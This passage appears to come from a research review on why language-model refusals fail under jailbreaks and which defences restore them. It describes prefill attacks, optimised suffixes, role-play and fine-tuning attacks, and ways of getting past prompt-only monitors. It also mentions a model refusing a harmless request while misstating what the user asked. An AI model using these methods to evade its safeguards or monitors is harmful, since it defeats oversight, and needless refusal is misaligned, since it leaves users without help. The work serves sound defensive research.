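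The prompt hid a dangerous word in a small puzzle and asked for instructions. Claude solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence that began to comply, and then refused. According to the graph, separate features each promoted a piece of the word, and the pieces came together only in the output, so the model had no representation of the whole word to recognise as harmful before writing it.

Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests became active, but only about 30% and 10% as strongly as on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the dangerous word with the request for instructions. When they artificially activated a feature that combines the two, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%.

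The model made the connection once it had restated the request in its own words. The combined features then reached about 80% of their normal strength, but the probability of refusing was only about 5%. Slightly later, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving details. After that, the model almost always finished the sentence or clause before refusing. In the graph, features that mark a new sentence and the harm features together promoted the switch to refusal. The jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the response contained no punctuation.

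This case fits the idea that a response tends to continue as it began, and adds a reason why that tendency can end when a sentence does. Grammar leaves few places for a refusal to start mid-sentence, so the model can represent the request as harmful while giving refusal tokens little probability. This constraint may also be why Park and colleagues' margin was hard to interpret mid-sentence. Measuring the margin only at sentence boundaries might better show whether the model is ready to refuse. The constraint would also matter for Deng and colleagues' results, since a 32-token response may stop before the first sentence ends.

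The evidence for the role of new sentences is somewhat mixed. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features but held the model's attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, and more directly. When they let the attention patterns change too, it kept complying. The features therefore act mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graphs do not explain. The graphs also cannot show why a feature failed to activate, which is what researchers need to know when a jailbreak prevents refusal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose this example because it was one of them.

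A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found the same grammatical pressure favouring refusal. The researchers disguised the dangerous word in a simpler way, and Claude refused, apparently more often than it refused the plain request. The graph suggested that the verb in the request had little effect on the refusal, so they replaced it to make the request harmless. Claude still refused, and its opening sentence wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make the weapon. Because the sentence began by saying what Claude would not do, it had to end with a harmful activity. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence ended with the harmless activity the user had asked about.

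## Experiments that intervene on outputs and activations in the same model

Fixing the opening of a model's response can make it answer a request that its activations represent as harmful. To find out why that representation doesn't prevent the answer, a researcher can fix the opening and then change the activations while the model continues. Kwon did this mainly on the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated several tests on Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The opening was a short phrase agreeing to the request, and a response counted as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases.

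### An unchanged harm signal

Kwon trained a probe on harmful and harmless requests. It reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and returns a score between 0 and 1. Since no token attends to later ones, the probe receives the same activation with and without the opening. As Kwon acknowledges, the intact harm signal therefore follows from the architecture, not from the experiment. The experiment could still have shown a weak signal or continued refusals, but it showed neither.

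| Model | Harmful requests refused, no opening | Refused after the opening | Mean probe score, harmful requests answered | Mean probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model answered scored about as high as those it refused (0.975 and 0.966). Kwon takes this to mean that a weaker harm signal does not explain compliance. But the refused group contains harmful requests given without the opening. The model refused all of these and answered 97 of 100 with the opening, so the two groups contain nearly the same requests and their scores could hardly have differed. A fair comparison needs both refused and answered requests under the same opening.

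A weaker opening produced such a split, with 41 refusals and 29 answers. The model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with a higher harm score. The score predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.63 at the layer Kwon used for most other tests and 0.72 at the best layer, while the request's length and number of alarming words had almost no predictive value. The harm signal may therefore have some influence when the opening alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. However, with only 70 requests, an AUC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is barely distinguishable from chance, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the 0.72.

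### Restoring the harm signal

In one causal test, Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the response with the average activation for harmful requests. Refusals returned in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer. Inserting the average activation for *harmless* requests restored refusals equally well, so the test did not show that restoring the harm signal was responsible. Either replacement overwrites what the network had computed at that position, which interrupts the continuation, and the model then defaults to refusing. Kwon therefore attributed the refusals to this disruption and discarded the result.

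A narrower test adds only the harm direction, at the response positions. At layer 12, this brought refusals of harmful requests back to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. At layer 8, the figures were 33% and 16%. When Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, it restored 42% at layer 12, compared with 13% for random directions.

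The 24 random directions restored between 0% and 60% of refusals. At least one restored more than the harm direction did at layer 12, and four restored more at layer 8, so a random direction has about a one in six chance of beating the harm direction at that layer. The harm direction clearly beats a typical random direction, but some of the effect must come from disturbing the continuation in a way unrelated to harm.

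The intervention was fairly selective, since at layer 12 the model refused only 12% of harmless requests. Adding the same direction at every position, including the prompt's, raised refusals of harmful requests to 58% but also raised refusals of harmless ones to 40%. Changing the prompt's activations apparently makes the model represent harmless requests as harmful too. Kwon uses this to explain why the search over layers and strengths described earlier found no setting that avoided refusals of harmless requests. The explanation is uncertain because the paper's appendix describes that search as limited to the response positions.

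### Early and late positions

Kwon tested where the harm signal has to return by splitting a window of 22 positions (the opening and the next 18 tokens) into two halves. Adding the harm direction in the first half restored 42% of refusals, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it in the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Adding it at the first position alone restored 9%, so the important region is longer than one token.

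The result of the late intervention is less conclusive than it looks, because starting halfway through the window leaves only 11 tokens for a stock refusal phrase to appear. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku usually finished its sentence before refusing. A small model that did the same might not refuse soon enough to be counted.

Within the first half, the intervention had to include the positions of the fixed opening to be effective. When Kwon changed only the tokens the model had generated, at most 3% of refusals returned. Longer and more committal openings were also harder to reverse. The intervention restored 86% of refusals after a very short opening but at most 12% after a detailed one. Both results suggest that the intervention works by weakening the opening's effect on later positions.

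Later work found, however, that changes at the generated tokens can be effective. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) fixed the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and strengthened refusal-related directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. Intervening only on the tokens that followed reduced the attack success rate on one set of requests from 90.4% to 6.4% on Llama and from 91.7% to 4.8% on Qwen. They changed many layers at once, adjusted the strength at each token and generated up to 512 tokens, whereas Kwon added a fixed amount of one direction at one layer. The early positions may therefore matter most only when the intervention is weak and is judged over a short stretch of text.

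### Transplanting the refusal state

Kwon also averaged the model's activations early in the response, once when it refused plain requests and once when it continued the fixed opening. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations in new responses that began with the opening raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 74%. Adding a random vector of the same size restored no refusals. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the difference vector and 2% with the random one.

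The difference between two averages is a single vector, computed in the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. It works better than the harm direction because it comes from a more relevant comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that refusal needs more than one direction, although Kwon describes the intervention as restoring the model's full refusal state, in contrast to a single direction.

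The control is also weaker than Kwon suggests. Kwon writes that the transplant passed the test that had overturned the 100% result, but that test used activations from harmless requests, while the transplant's control used a random vector. The equivalent control would transplant the difference between responses to *harmless* requests with and without the opening. If that also caused refusals of harmful requests, the transplant's effect would be another case of disruption.

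It is also unclear what the vector represents, because a refusing model's activations reflect the words of the refusal as well as any decision to refuse. The transplant might make the network treat the text so far as the start of a refusal and continue it. But if that were the whole explanation, the model should have refused harmless requests too, and the same vector raised their refusal rate only from 12% to 18%. The content of the request still mattered after the opening was in place, which is the best evidence in the study that the intact harm signal can affect the response once something weakens the opening's influence.

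### Blocking attention to the opening

The opening can influence the generated tokens only through attention, so Kwon reduced or removed that attention. At each position, a softmax over attention scores determines the weight on each earlier token, just as a softmax over logits determines token probabilities. Adding ln(1 − λ) to a token's score multiplies its weight by 1 − λ before renormalisation, so λ = 0.5 halves the weight and λ = 1 reduces it to zero.

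The opening received about 8% of the attention. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount from other tokens in the prompt. Blocking an arbitrary set of tokens without matching the amount could cause much greater damage, because a few template tokens receive far more attention than the opening does.

The table gives the results of removing the link completely. "Early" means the first nine generated tokens, and "harmful content" means that an automatic rule found substantive instructions in the response.

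| Attention removed | Refusals, aligned 1.5B | Harmful content, aligned 1.5B | Harmful content, base 1.5B | Harmful content, base 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% | 68% |
| To the opening, early | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| To the opening, late | 4% | 53% | 61% | 68% |
| Same amount, to other prompt tokens | 1% | 50% | 64% | 66% |

In the aligned model, early blocking reduced harmful content by 33 percentage points but raised refusals by only 21, so some responses became neither harmful nor recognisable refusals. This was clearer with blocking throughout the response, which cut harmful content to 3% but raised refusals to only 29%. Halving the attention had no effect. Under early blocking, the model refused only 4% of harmless requests. Phi-3-mini gave similar results, with refusals rising from 1% to 25%.

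Blocking tests only how the opening continues to affect the model after the first generated token. It cannot show how the opening first diverts the model, because the network computes the logits for that token at the opening's last position, before any later token attends to the opening.

### Why the base model matters

The opening's influence on the rest of the answer has two possible explanations. The opening might suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise interrupt the answer, or the model might just be continuing the preceding text, as any language model does. Both explanations predict that blocking attention to the opening will reduce harmful content in the aligned model. But if the opening worked mainly by suppressing a mechanism that safety training creates, the base model's answers should depend on it much less.

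Harmful answers from the base models depended on the opening just as much as those from the aligned model. Early blocking removed 61% of the harmful content in the 1.5-billion-parameter base model (from 64% to 25%) and 65% in the aligned one (from 51% to 18%), while the matched control had almost no effect in either. The result was similar in the 7-billion-parameter base model. Ordinary continuation is therefore enough to explain why harmful answers depend on the opening, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account of autoregressive consistency. It also fits the result of a simpler test. When Kwon forced the aligned model to begin by agreeing to an unrelated harmless task, it produced no harmful content and almost no refusals, so a complying tone alone was not enough to produce a harmful answer.

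Base models also refuse some requests, which weakens the base-model control. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In two of the models it examined, the base and chat versions used the same refusal direction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that adding a single token can cause or suppress refusal in Olmo-3-7B-Base. The opening might therefore suppress a weak refusal mechanism even in a base model.

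Kwon's setup reduces this problem, because the base model received the requests as plain text without chat formatting and did not refuse them. Its output probabilities also showed little sign of hidden refusal. Kwon measured where the probability went when blocking made the complying continuation less likely:

share going to refusal = rise in probability of refusal tokens / fall in probability of the complying continuation

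The complying continuation lost about 17 percentage points of probability in the base model and 5.6 in the aligned one. The share of that loss that went to refusal tokens was 0.03 in the base model and 0.24 in the aligned one, so refusal tokens gained roughly 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. Safety training therefore increased the shift toward refusal, but by less than the eightfold difference between the shares.

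This remainder could come from a suppressed safety mechanism recovering or from a learned tendency to refuse when no other continuation is likely, and the measurement is consistent with both. To look for its source, Kwon gave the MLPs at the early response positions the inputs they would have had without attention to the opening. This lowered the probability of compliance by 21 points in the aligned model and 25 in the base model, but raised the probability of refusal in the aligned model by only about 0.3 points. These MLPs therefore help produce the ordinary continuation, and the safety-specific part probably arises elsewhere.

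### Evidence from other models

Most of this evidence comes from one researcher working with small models. Kwon predicted the results of the attention experiment before running it and reports many controls that went against the original claims. This makes the work more credible but does not replace independent replication. The search for refusal phrases seems to have been adequate for the main result. In a sample of 50 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and a manual reading found that 45 of those were harmful. The search was less accurate after the harm direction had restored some refusals, because many of the remaining responses were vague or evasive. The 48% figure may therefore understate how often the intervention made the response safe.

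The fixed opening also works on somewhat larger models, reducing refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Blocking attention to the opening in the aligned 7B model removed the harmful content but did not restore refusals as it had in smaller models. The refusal rate was 20% with blocking and 24% without it. This is easier to explain if refusal is one of several things a model may do when the continuation breaks down than if blocking releases a suppressed safety mechanism.

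The nearest independent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tracked both signals in Llama-3.1-8B through the opening and into the response. They defined each signal by a set of words, such as words for apology or danger, and estimated how later layers transform an activation to find the directions that promote those words. They scored each signal in standard deviations above the average for harmless text.

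| Outcome | Refusal signal over the opening | Harm signal over the opening | Refusal signal while generating | Harm signal while generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded (383 runs) | 1.57 → 0.72 | 1.55 → 1.30 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Attack failed (189 runs) | 2.16 → 1.66 | 1.56 → 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal signal faded as the model processed the opening, while the harm signal stayed well above normal. This agrees with Kwon's account, in which the model registers harm but fails to act on it, and also indicates that refusal is lost gradually. However, the low refusal signal during successful answers is partly a result of how the signal is defined, because it comes from refusal words, and a model that is refusing will be close to producing them.

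One of their measurements conflicts with Kwon's result with the weaker opening. Just before the opening, the harm signal was slightly stronger for requests on which the attack later succeeded (3.80) than for those on which it failed (3.38). This doesn't support the idea that more obviously harmful requests are better protected. It also doesn't show that a strong signal makes an attack easier, because the runs came from three sets of requests that may differ in both harm and difficulty.

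Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem that undid the 100% result. On a small Gemma 4 model, adjusting random directions cut the attack success rate from 82.7% to 0.3%, almost as far as adjusting refusal directions did. On the other three models, adjusting random directions left the rate between 34.5% and 49.5%. So disturbing the activations can be enough to stop an attack on some models, and a study that tested only one model without this control could easily mistake disruption for a restored safety mechanism.

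Much larger models may respond differently to a fixed opening, because they can sometimes tell that they did not write it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that aligned models are more certain of the next token when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters, the size of Kwon's main model, and largest at about 70 billion.

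G. and Lindsey also combined a fixed opening with activation patching, on harmless topics. Llama-3.1-70B could often report that someone else had written the start of its answer. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a message that asked for the topic of the opening. On four of five topics, the probability of this report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01. The model had evidently been comparing the opening with what it had computed over the prompt. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after researchers had inserted text arguing for the opposite one, sometimes without identifying the text as foreign. Information from the prompt may therefore influence a large model's response more than it did in the models Kwon tested.

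### A monitor that reads the prompt

A fixed opening to the response cannot affect a monitor that reads only the prompt's activations. Kwon reported a perfect detection score for such a monitor, but that score measures only how well the probe separates harmful from harmless requests. Many services already run a classifier on the user's message, which a fixed opening likewise cannot affect.

The perfect score also depends on easy test data. The harmful requests came from the same collection as the training examples, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. On a separate test set designed to include harmless questions with alarming words, the probe wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless questions. The harmful requests in that set scored 0.49 on average, just under the threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.97 for requests like those it had trained on. Adding a second source of harmful examples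 raised the average to 0.89 but also raised the false alarm rate to 64%. So the probe responds to more than vocabulary, but its accuracy depends heavily on how people phrase their requests.

This immunity does not hold when an attack changes the prompt. Kwon found that encodings the model could not decode removed most of the harm signal, while role-play usually left it in place. The rewriting and code attacks in Chua and colleagues' study also suppressed the signal. A prompt-side monitor would tend to miss attacks that remove or suppress it.

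Yang and colleagues' method uses a similar check to decide whether to intervene. On Qwen3.5-4B, the check reacted to between 89% and 99% of requests altered by three kinds of prompt attack. However, it responds to whichever is stronger, the harm signal or the refusal signal, so it doesn't show which signal remained after the attack. In another test, 100 conversations led up to a harmful request over several turns. The check never reacted in 16 of them, and 13 of those 16 ended in a harmful response, compared with one of the other 84.

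Reading activations partway through a response can help identify harmful conversations that are hard to identify from the prompt alone. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a response and read the activations at those tokens. A simple classifier using these activations separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Classifiers that used the last generated token instead did consistently worse. For conversations that included adversarial prompts, the harmful and harmless activations immediately after the prompt overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, though such a plot discards most of the information a classifier could use.

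The inserted tokens, which mark the start of a turn, often brought back refusal as well. On Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate returned to over 95% even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model could evidently still refuse after the opening. The signal to refuse need not come from the original request, because at that point the model can also attend to the harmful text in its own response.

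### What could extend to prompt jailbreaks

The finding about ordinary continuation is the most likely to extend to prompt jailbreaks. Once a response has started to comply, later tokens can attend to its opening whether a researcher fixed it or the model generated it. If a prompt jailbreak produces the same opening, the model should therefore have the same tendency to continue from it. But the altered prompt also remains in the context, and it may keep affecting the answer independently of the opening, as an instruction to stay in character would.

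The fixed-opening experiments leave the prompt's activations unchanged, so they cannot show how a jailbreak makes the model produce a complying opening, or that a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful.

Repeating the attention experiment on real jailbreaks would help separate these influences. A researcher could have the model generate its own complying opening under a jailbreak prompt, then block attention either to that opening or to an equal share of the jailbreak text. If only blocking the opening stopped the harmful answer, the prompt would have had most of its effect by the time the response began. If blocking the jailbreak text also stopped it, the jailbreak would depend on something that a fixed opening does not reproduce.

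## Defences as tests of the explanations

Most of the experiments so far start with a model that refuses and find a change that makes it comply. A defence leaves the attack in place and changes the model or its output, which may restore refusal. If an explanation identifies the cause of a failure, a defence that removes this cause should stop the failures the explanation covers and have little effect on others.

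In the two-step example, suppose one defence forces every response to open with a refusal. Another leaves the opening unchanged but lowers the probability of harmful text after a complying start from 0.90 to 0.05. The table gives the total probability of harmful text.

| Case | No defence | Opening forced to refuse | Less harm after a complying start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
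| First token fixed to comply by an attacker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Jailbreak A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Both defences stop Jailbreak A, but neither has much effect on Jailbreak B, in which the model refuses and then supplies the material anyway. To stop Jailbreak B as well, a defence would have to change something that these two don't.

Real defences are harder to interpret because they seldom change only one of these probabilities. A model that refused everything would stop every attack without supporting any explanation, so tests of a defence must also count the harmless requests the model refuses. A defence can also work without removing the cause of the weakness. Kwon's prompt-side monitor can flag a harmful request paired with a fixed opening without changing the opening's effect, and Park and colleagues' stopping rule cuts off responses with unusual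 margins, whatever caused them. An attack tuned to the original model may also fail after almost any change to it, so attacks by people who know about the defence are a better test of whether the weakness is gone or has only moved.

### Reweighting the first two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, started from an observation about jailbroken models. Tokens that begin a refusal often remained among the most likely first tokens, even when a complying token was far ahead of them. The defence raises their probability with the help of an "expert", a copy of the model fine-tuned on up to 72 of its own refusals. For each of the first two response tokens, the software takes the tokens that both models rank highly and computes

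P(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. It then rescales the results to sum to 1. From the third token onward, the original model continues alone.

Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.80 to complying, 0.15 to refusing and 0.05 to a third token, while the expert assigns 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The expert on its own would still usually comply. The formula triples the difference between the two models' probabilities, which lowers complying to 0.20 and raises refusing to 0.75.

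On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes from 100% to 4% and that of a nested-fiction prompt from 100% to 0%. When the expert model wrote the whole response, the rates were 8% and 0%. Changing only the first two tokens therefore protected the model about as well as using the expert throughout, which supports the view that these attacks depend on how the response begins. The comparison is slightly uneven because SafeDecoding's formula pushes those two tokens further towards refusal than the expert does.

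Xu and colleagues measured success by searching responses for refusal phrases, which can count a harmful response as a refusal. On another model, Guanaco, the defence reduced the success rate of the nested-fiction prompt from 100% to 2%. GPT-4 rated the same responses for harm from 1 to 5 and gave them an average of 2.54. If the 98% with a refusal phrase had all been harmless, the average could not have exceeded 1.08, so many of them must also have contained harmful text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 31 of 250 responses rejected the request and then went along with it, which is how Jailbreak B works.

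The defence was also much weaker on Dolphin, which its developer had trained not to refuse. The nested-fiction prompt still succeeded every time, and the success rate of a role-play attack fell only from 89% to 65%. Starting a response as a refusal seems to help less when the model has little tendency to continue refusing.

Xu and colleagues measured the defence's effect on helpfulness by scoring answers to ordinary questions, rather than by counting refusals of harmless requests. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by about 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama-2. Using the expert alone nearly halved Vicuna's score, since it tended to refuse harmless prompts too. Xu and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it, although they suggest randomising its settings to make it harder to evade.

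### Forcing a single token

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler rule that comes close to the test proposed for Jailbreak A. The researchers collect 72 refusals from a model and record how often each token comes first. The software draws the first token of every response from this distribution, whether or not the request is harmful, and the model writes the rest normally. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all 72 refusals began with "I", so the rule makes every response begin with that word.

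The word "I" can begin a refusal or a friendly answer, so unlike a full refusal phrase, it doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The table gives GPT-4's average harm scores without and with the rule. These are more informative here than success rates, which again came from a search for refusal phrases. On Qwen, for example, the evolved role-play had an 18% success rate by that search, although its responses had an average harm score of 4.34.

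| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 4.88 → 1.08 | 1.36 → 1.06 |
| Automatically evolved role-play | 4.94 → 1.00 | 4.34 → 1.20 |
| Request reworded by another model | 4.64 → 1.34 | 2.88 → 1.90 |
| Nested fiction | 3.84 → 1.14 | 3.54 → 2.36 |
| Request rewritten inside another task | 3.40 → 2.10 | 4.10 → 2.22 |
| Automatically varied template | 3.98 → 1.00 | 3.16 → 1.76 |
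| Instruction not to refuse | 3.84 → 1.24 | 2.28 → 1.16 |

On Vicuna, one token stopped most of these attacks almost completely, so they evidently needed the response to open differently. The model still answered most harmless requests after the same token. Its refusals must therefore have depended on something in the jailbroken prompt as well as on the token, as one would expect if many jailbreaks leave the harm signal at least partly intact.

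The attack that rewrites the request as part of another task kept much of its effect on both models. In one failure that Gu and colleagues describe, the prompt asked for completed code, and Vicuna continued from the forced "I" by saying that it had improved the code, then supplied the harmful content. A prompt that strongly demands a particular format can evidently determine what follows the first token.

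Gu and colleagues argue that the token activates a safety state learned during alignment, rather than just steering the text. As a control, they forced a neutral greeting instead. Against the attack that rewords the request, the greeting reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 46%, while the safety token reduced it to 6%. On Llama-2, the greeting left the rate at 18%, while the safety token reduced it to 0%. Displacing the usual opening accounts for about half of the effect on Vicuna and none of it on Llama-2. The rest does not have to involve a special safety state, because "I" is a common way to start a refusal in ordinary text and a greeting is not. Forcing each token on a base model would show how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

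The rule's side effects varied between models. On 250 safe questions with alarming wording, Gemma-2 refused 12.0% without the rule and 20.8% with it, an increase of 22 questions. The other three models refused between 1 and 2 percentage points more. The rule also reduced Qwen's score on a programming test from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after the researchers removed the extra introductory text. They call this loss marginal, but a drop of 8.6 percentage points seems larger than that. Forcing four tokens instead of one made Llama-2 only about 3% safer but cut the quality of its ordinary answers by 23.5%, compared with 1.5% for one token.

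Gu and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence. The first added instructions that discouraged the usual continuations of a refusal, and the second optimised suffixes to produce a friendly continuation after the forced token. Neither succeeded. In a published example of the second attack, Llama-2 began by saying it was happy to help and then declined, so a response that begins cooperatively can still end in refusal. But the researchers optimised these suffixes only on Llama-2 and reused them on the other three models. They tried only 20 requests, so even on Llama-2 the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

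### Teaching a model to recover

Training can change how a model continues after it has begun to comply, which forcing the first token cannot do. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", in which a response begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. For a request x with harmful answer h and refusal r, they minimised

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

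Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was chosen at random between 1 and 100. The training data combined 256 such examples with harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers.

After retraining, the model's output probabilities differed much more from the base model's at later positions in a harmful answer, and attack success rates fell.

| Attack | Before | After |
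|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Fixed opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The fixed openings resemble the training examples, so their failure shows mainly that the model learned what it was taught. The other two attacks are a better test of the explanation, because neither appeared in the training data. Both weakened, as we would expect if they worked partly by getting the model to start complying.

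The suffix result also suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On the retrained model, the openings that Qi and colleagues tried succeeded at most 4.5% of the time, but suffixes still succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same requests. Either the suffixes produced openings that the training had not covered, or they also changed how the model continued. The suffix figure is somewhat inflated because it averages the best three of ten optimisation runs, but only the suffix tests used standing instructions that encourage safety, which makes the gap more striking.

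Qi and colleagues optimised the suffixes directly on the retrained model, so this attack could adapt to the defence. They acknowledge that future attacks designed around the defence might do better. To check whether retraining had made the model less useful, they had a judge compare its answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The retrained model's answers won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. This comparison would probably miss a modest rise in refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming.

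Recovery training deepened the model's alignment and made it harder to undo, but further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still undid much of it. Attacks then succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The penalty that Qi and colleagues used to protect the first five tokens during fine-tuning tests a different claim, that fine-tuning destroys safety mainly by changing those tokens. At each position t, their method multiplies the usual training gradient by

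w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is the current probability of the training token divided by its probability in the original aligned model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of training, ρ is 1 and so is w. If the token becomes ten times as likely, w falls to 0.89 when β is 0.1, but to 0.02 when β is 2. A large β therefore nearly stops training at that position once the probability has risen substantially. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

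With this constraint, fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Applying the weak constraint at every position left the rate at 86.2%, so most of the reduction came from strengthening it at the first five tokens. Applying the strong constraint at every position lowered the rate further, to 0.5%, but prevented useful learning. After training on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when the constraint was strong only at the first five tokens and 41.7% with no constraint.

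These results support the shallow-alignment explanation better than the recovery examples do, because the constraint adds no new safety data. But the method also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this gradual start, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1%. In another attack, which trained the model to think of itself as completely obedient, the success rate was 69.6% without the gradual start and 8.1% with it. The gradual start alone did little against the harmful examples, so the constraint also contributed. A useful further control would constrain five later tokens instead of the opening ones.

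The three fine-tuning attacks came from earlier work, so none was designed to get around the constraint. An attacker who has the weights can train without the constraint, so it could protect a model only where a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers.

### Recovery at later positions

Teaching a model to recover from harmful openings should be enough if the weakness lies only in the first few tokens. But if the weakness is that a model tends to continue whatever it has started, harmful text in the middle of a refusal should remain dangerous until training covers that case too. Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, and their results for Llama-2 favoured the second explanation.

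Their method, adversarial safety alignment, looks for the points at which a model is easiest to divert. For each training refusal, it tries a 50-token piece of a harmful answer at 32 random positions. At each one, it computes

Φ = (average log-probability of continuing the harmful answer) − (average log-probability of the likeliest of four refusal phrases)

It then trains the model to refuse from the position with the highest Φ, where harmful continuation has the greatest advantage. Φ is a compliance–refusal margin over several tokens.

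The table gives attack success rates for two newer models after each kind of training.

| Model and training | Random position, 25 tokens | Random position, 100 tokens | Start of response, 25 tokens | Start of response, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful openings | 18.3% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful text anywhere | 1.9% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful openings | 13.2% | 24.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
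| Gemma-2-9B, harmful text anywhere | 0.3% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.2% |

Training on openings again left both models more exposed to short pieces of harmful text inserted later. Training on later positions did not protect the start equally well in both, and on Gemma it did worse than training on openings at both 25 and 100 tokens. Each model was safest in the situation most like its training.

Both kinds of training used pieces of harmful text 50 tokens long. When Llama-3.1 had trained on openings, fixed openings succeeded 4.2% of the time at 50 tokens but 20.6% at 75. If the model had learned a general rule to stop whenever it noticed harmful text, 25 more tokens should not have mattered so much. These results also fit the missing-examples explanation better, since the model recovers mainly in the kinds of context in which it has seen a recovery.

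Training on later positions also helped against prompt attacks on Llama-2. The success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% for optimised suffixes and from 7.5% to 1.0% for requests reworded by another model. These figures compare the retrained model with the original, but any extra safety training might help. A better comparison would be with a copy of the original given the same amount of ordinary refusal training.

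The suffix attack uses the weights of the model it targets, but Lyu and colleagues did not design an attack around the new training. In the insertion tests, they counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. This measure favours a model that has learned to produce such phrases, and it would miss cases where the model refused and then returned to a harmful answer. They do not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more often in general.

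### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

Defences that act on activations test explanations that cannot be told apart using output probabilities. Chua and colleagues built one such defence, HARC, on their analysis of three types of attack. It is based on the assumption that jailbreaks work by separating the harm signal from the refusal signal, so it trains the model to activate both in response to harmful requests.

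The training measures how closely the activation points along the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and along the refusal direction at the end of the template. Both measurements are cosine similarities, a and b. For a harmful request, the loss is

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where m is a target that both should reach. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of a or b. The same rule applies to the average activation over the first 32 response tokens, in case the model recognises the harm only once it has started to answer. Two further terms keep the model's outputs on harmless requests close to their original probabilities and train it to write explicit refusals of harmful ones.

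Suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. But the refusal term would still be 0.4 if a were 0.1. The loss therefore trains the model to produce both signals on harmful requests without requiring one to cause the other. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect, but they found that the two directions became more closely aligned in the layers they trained and in later ones.

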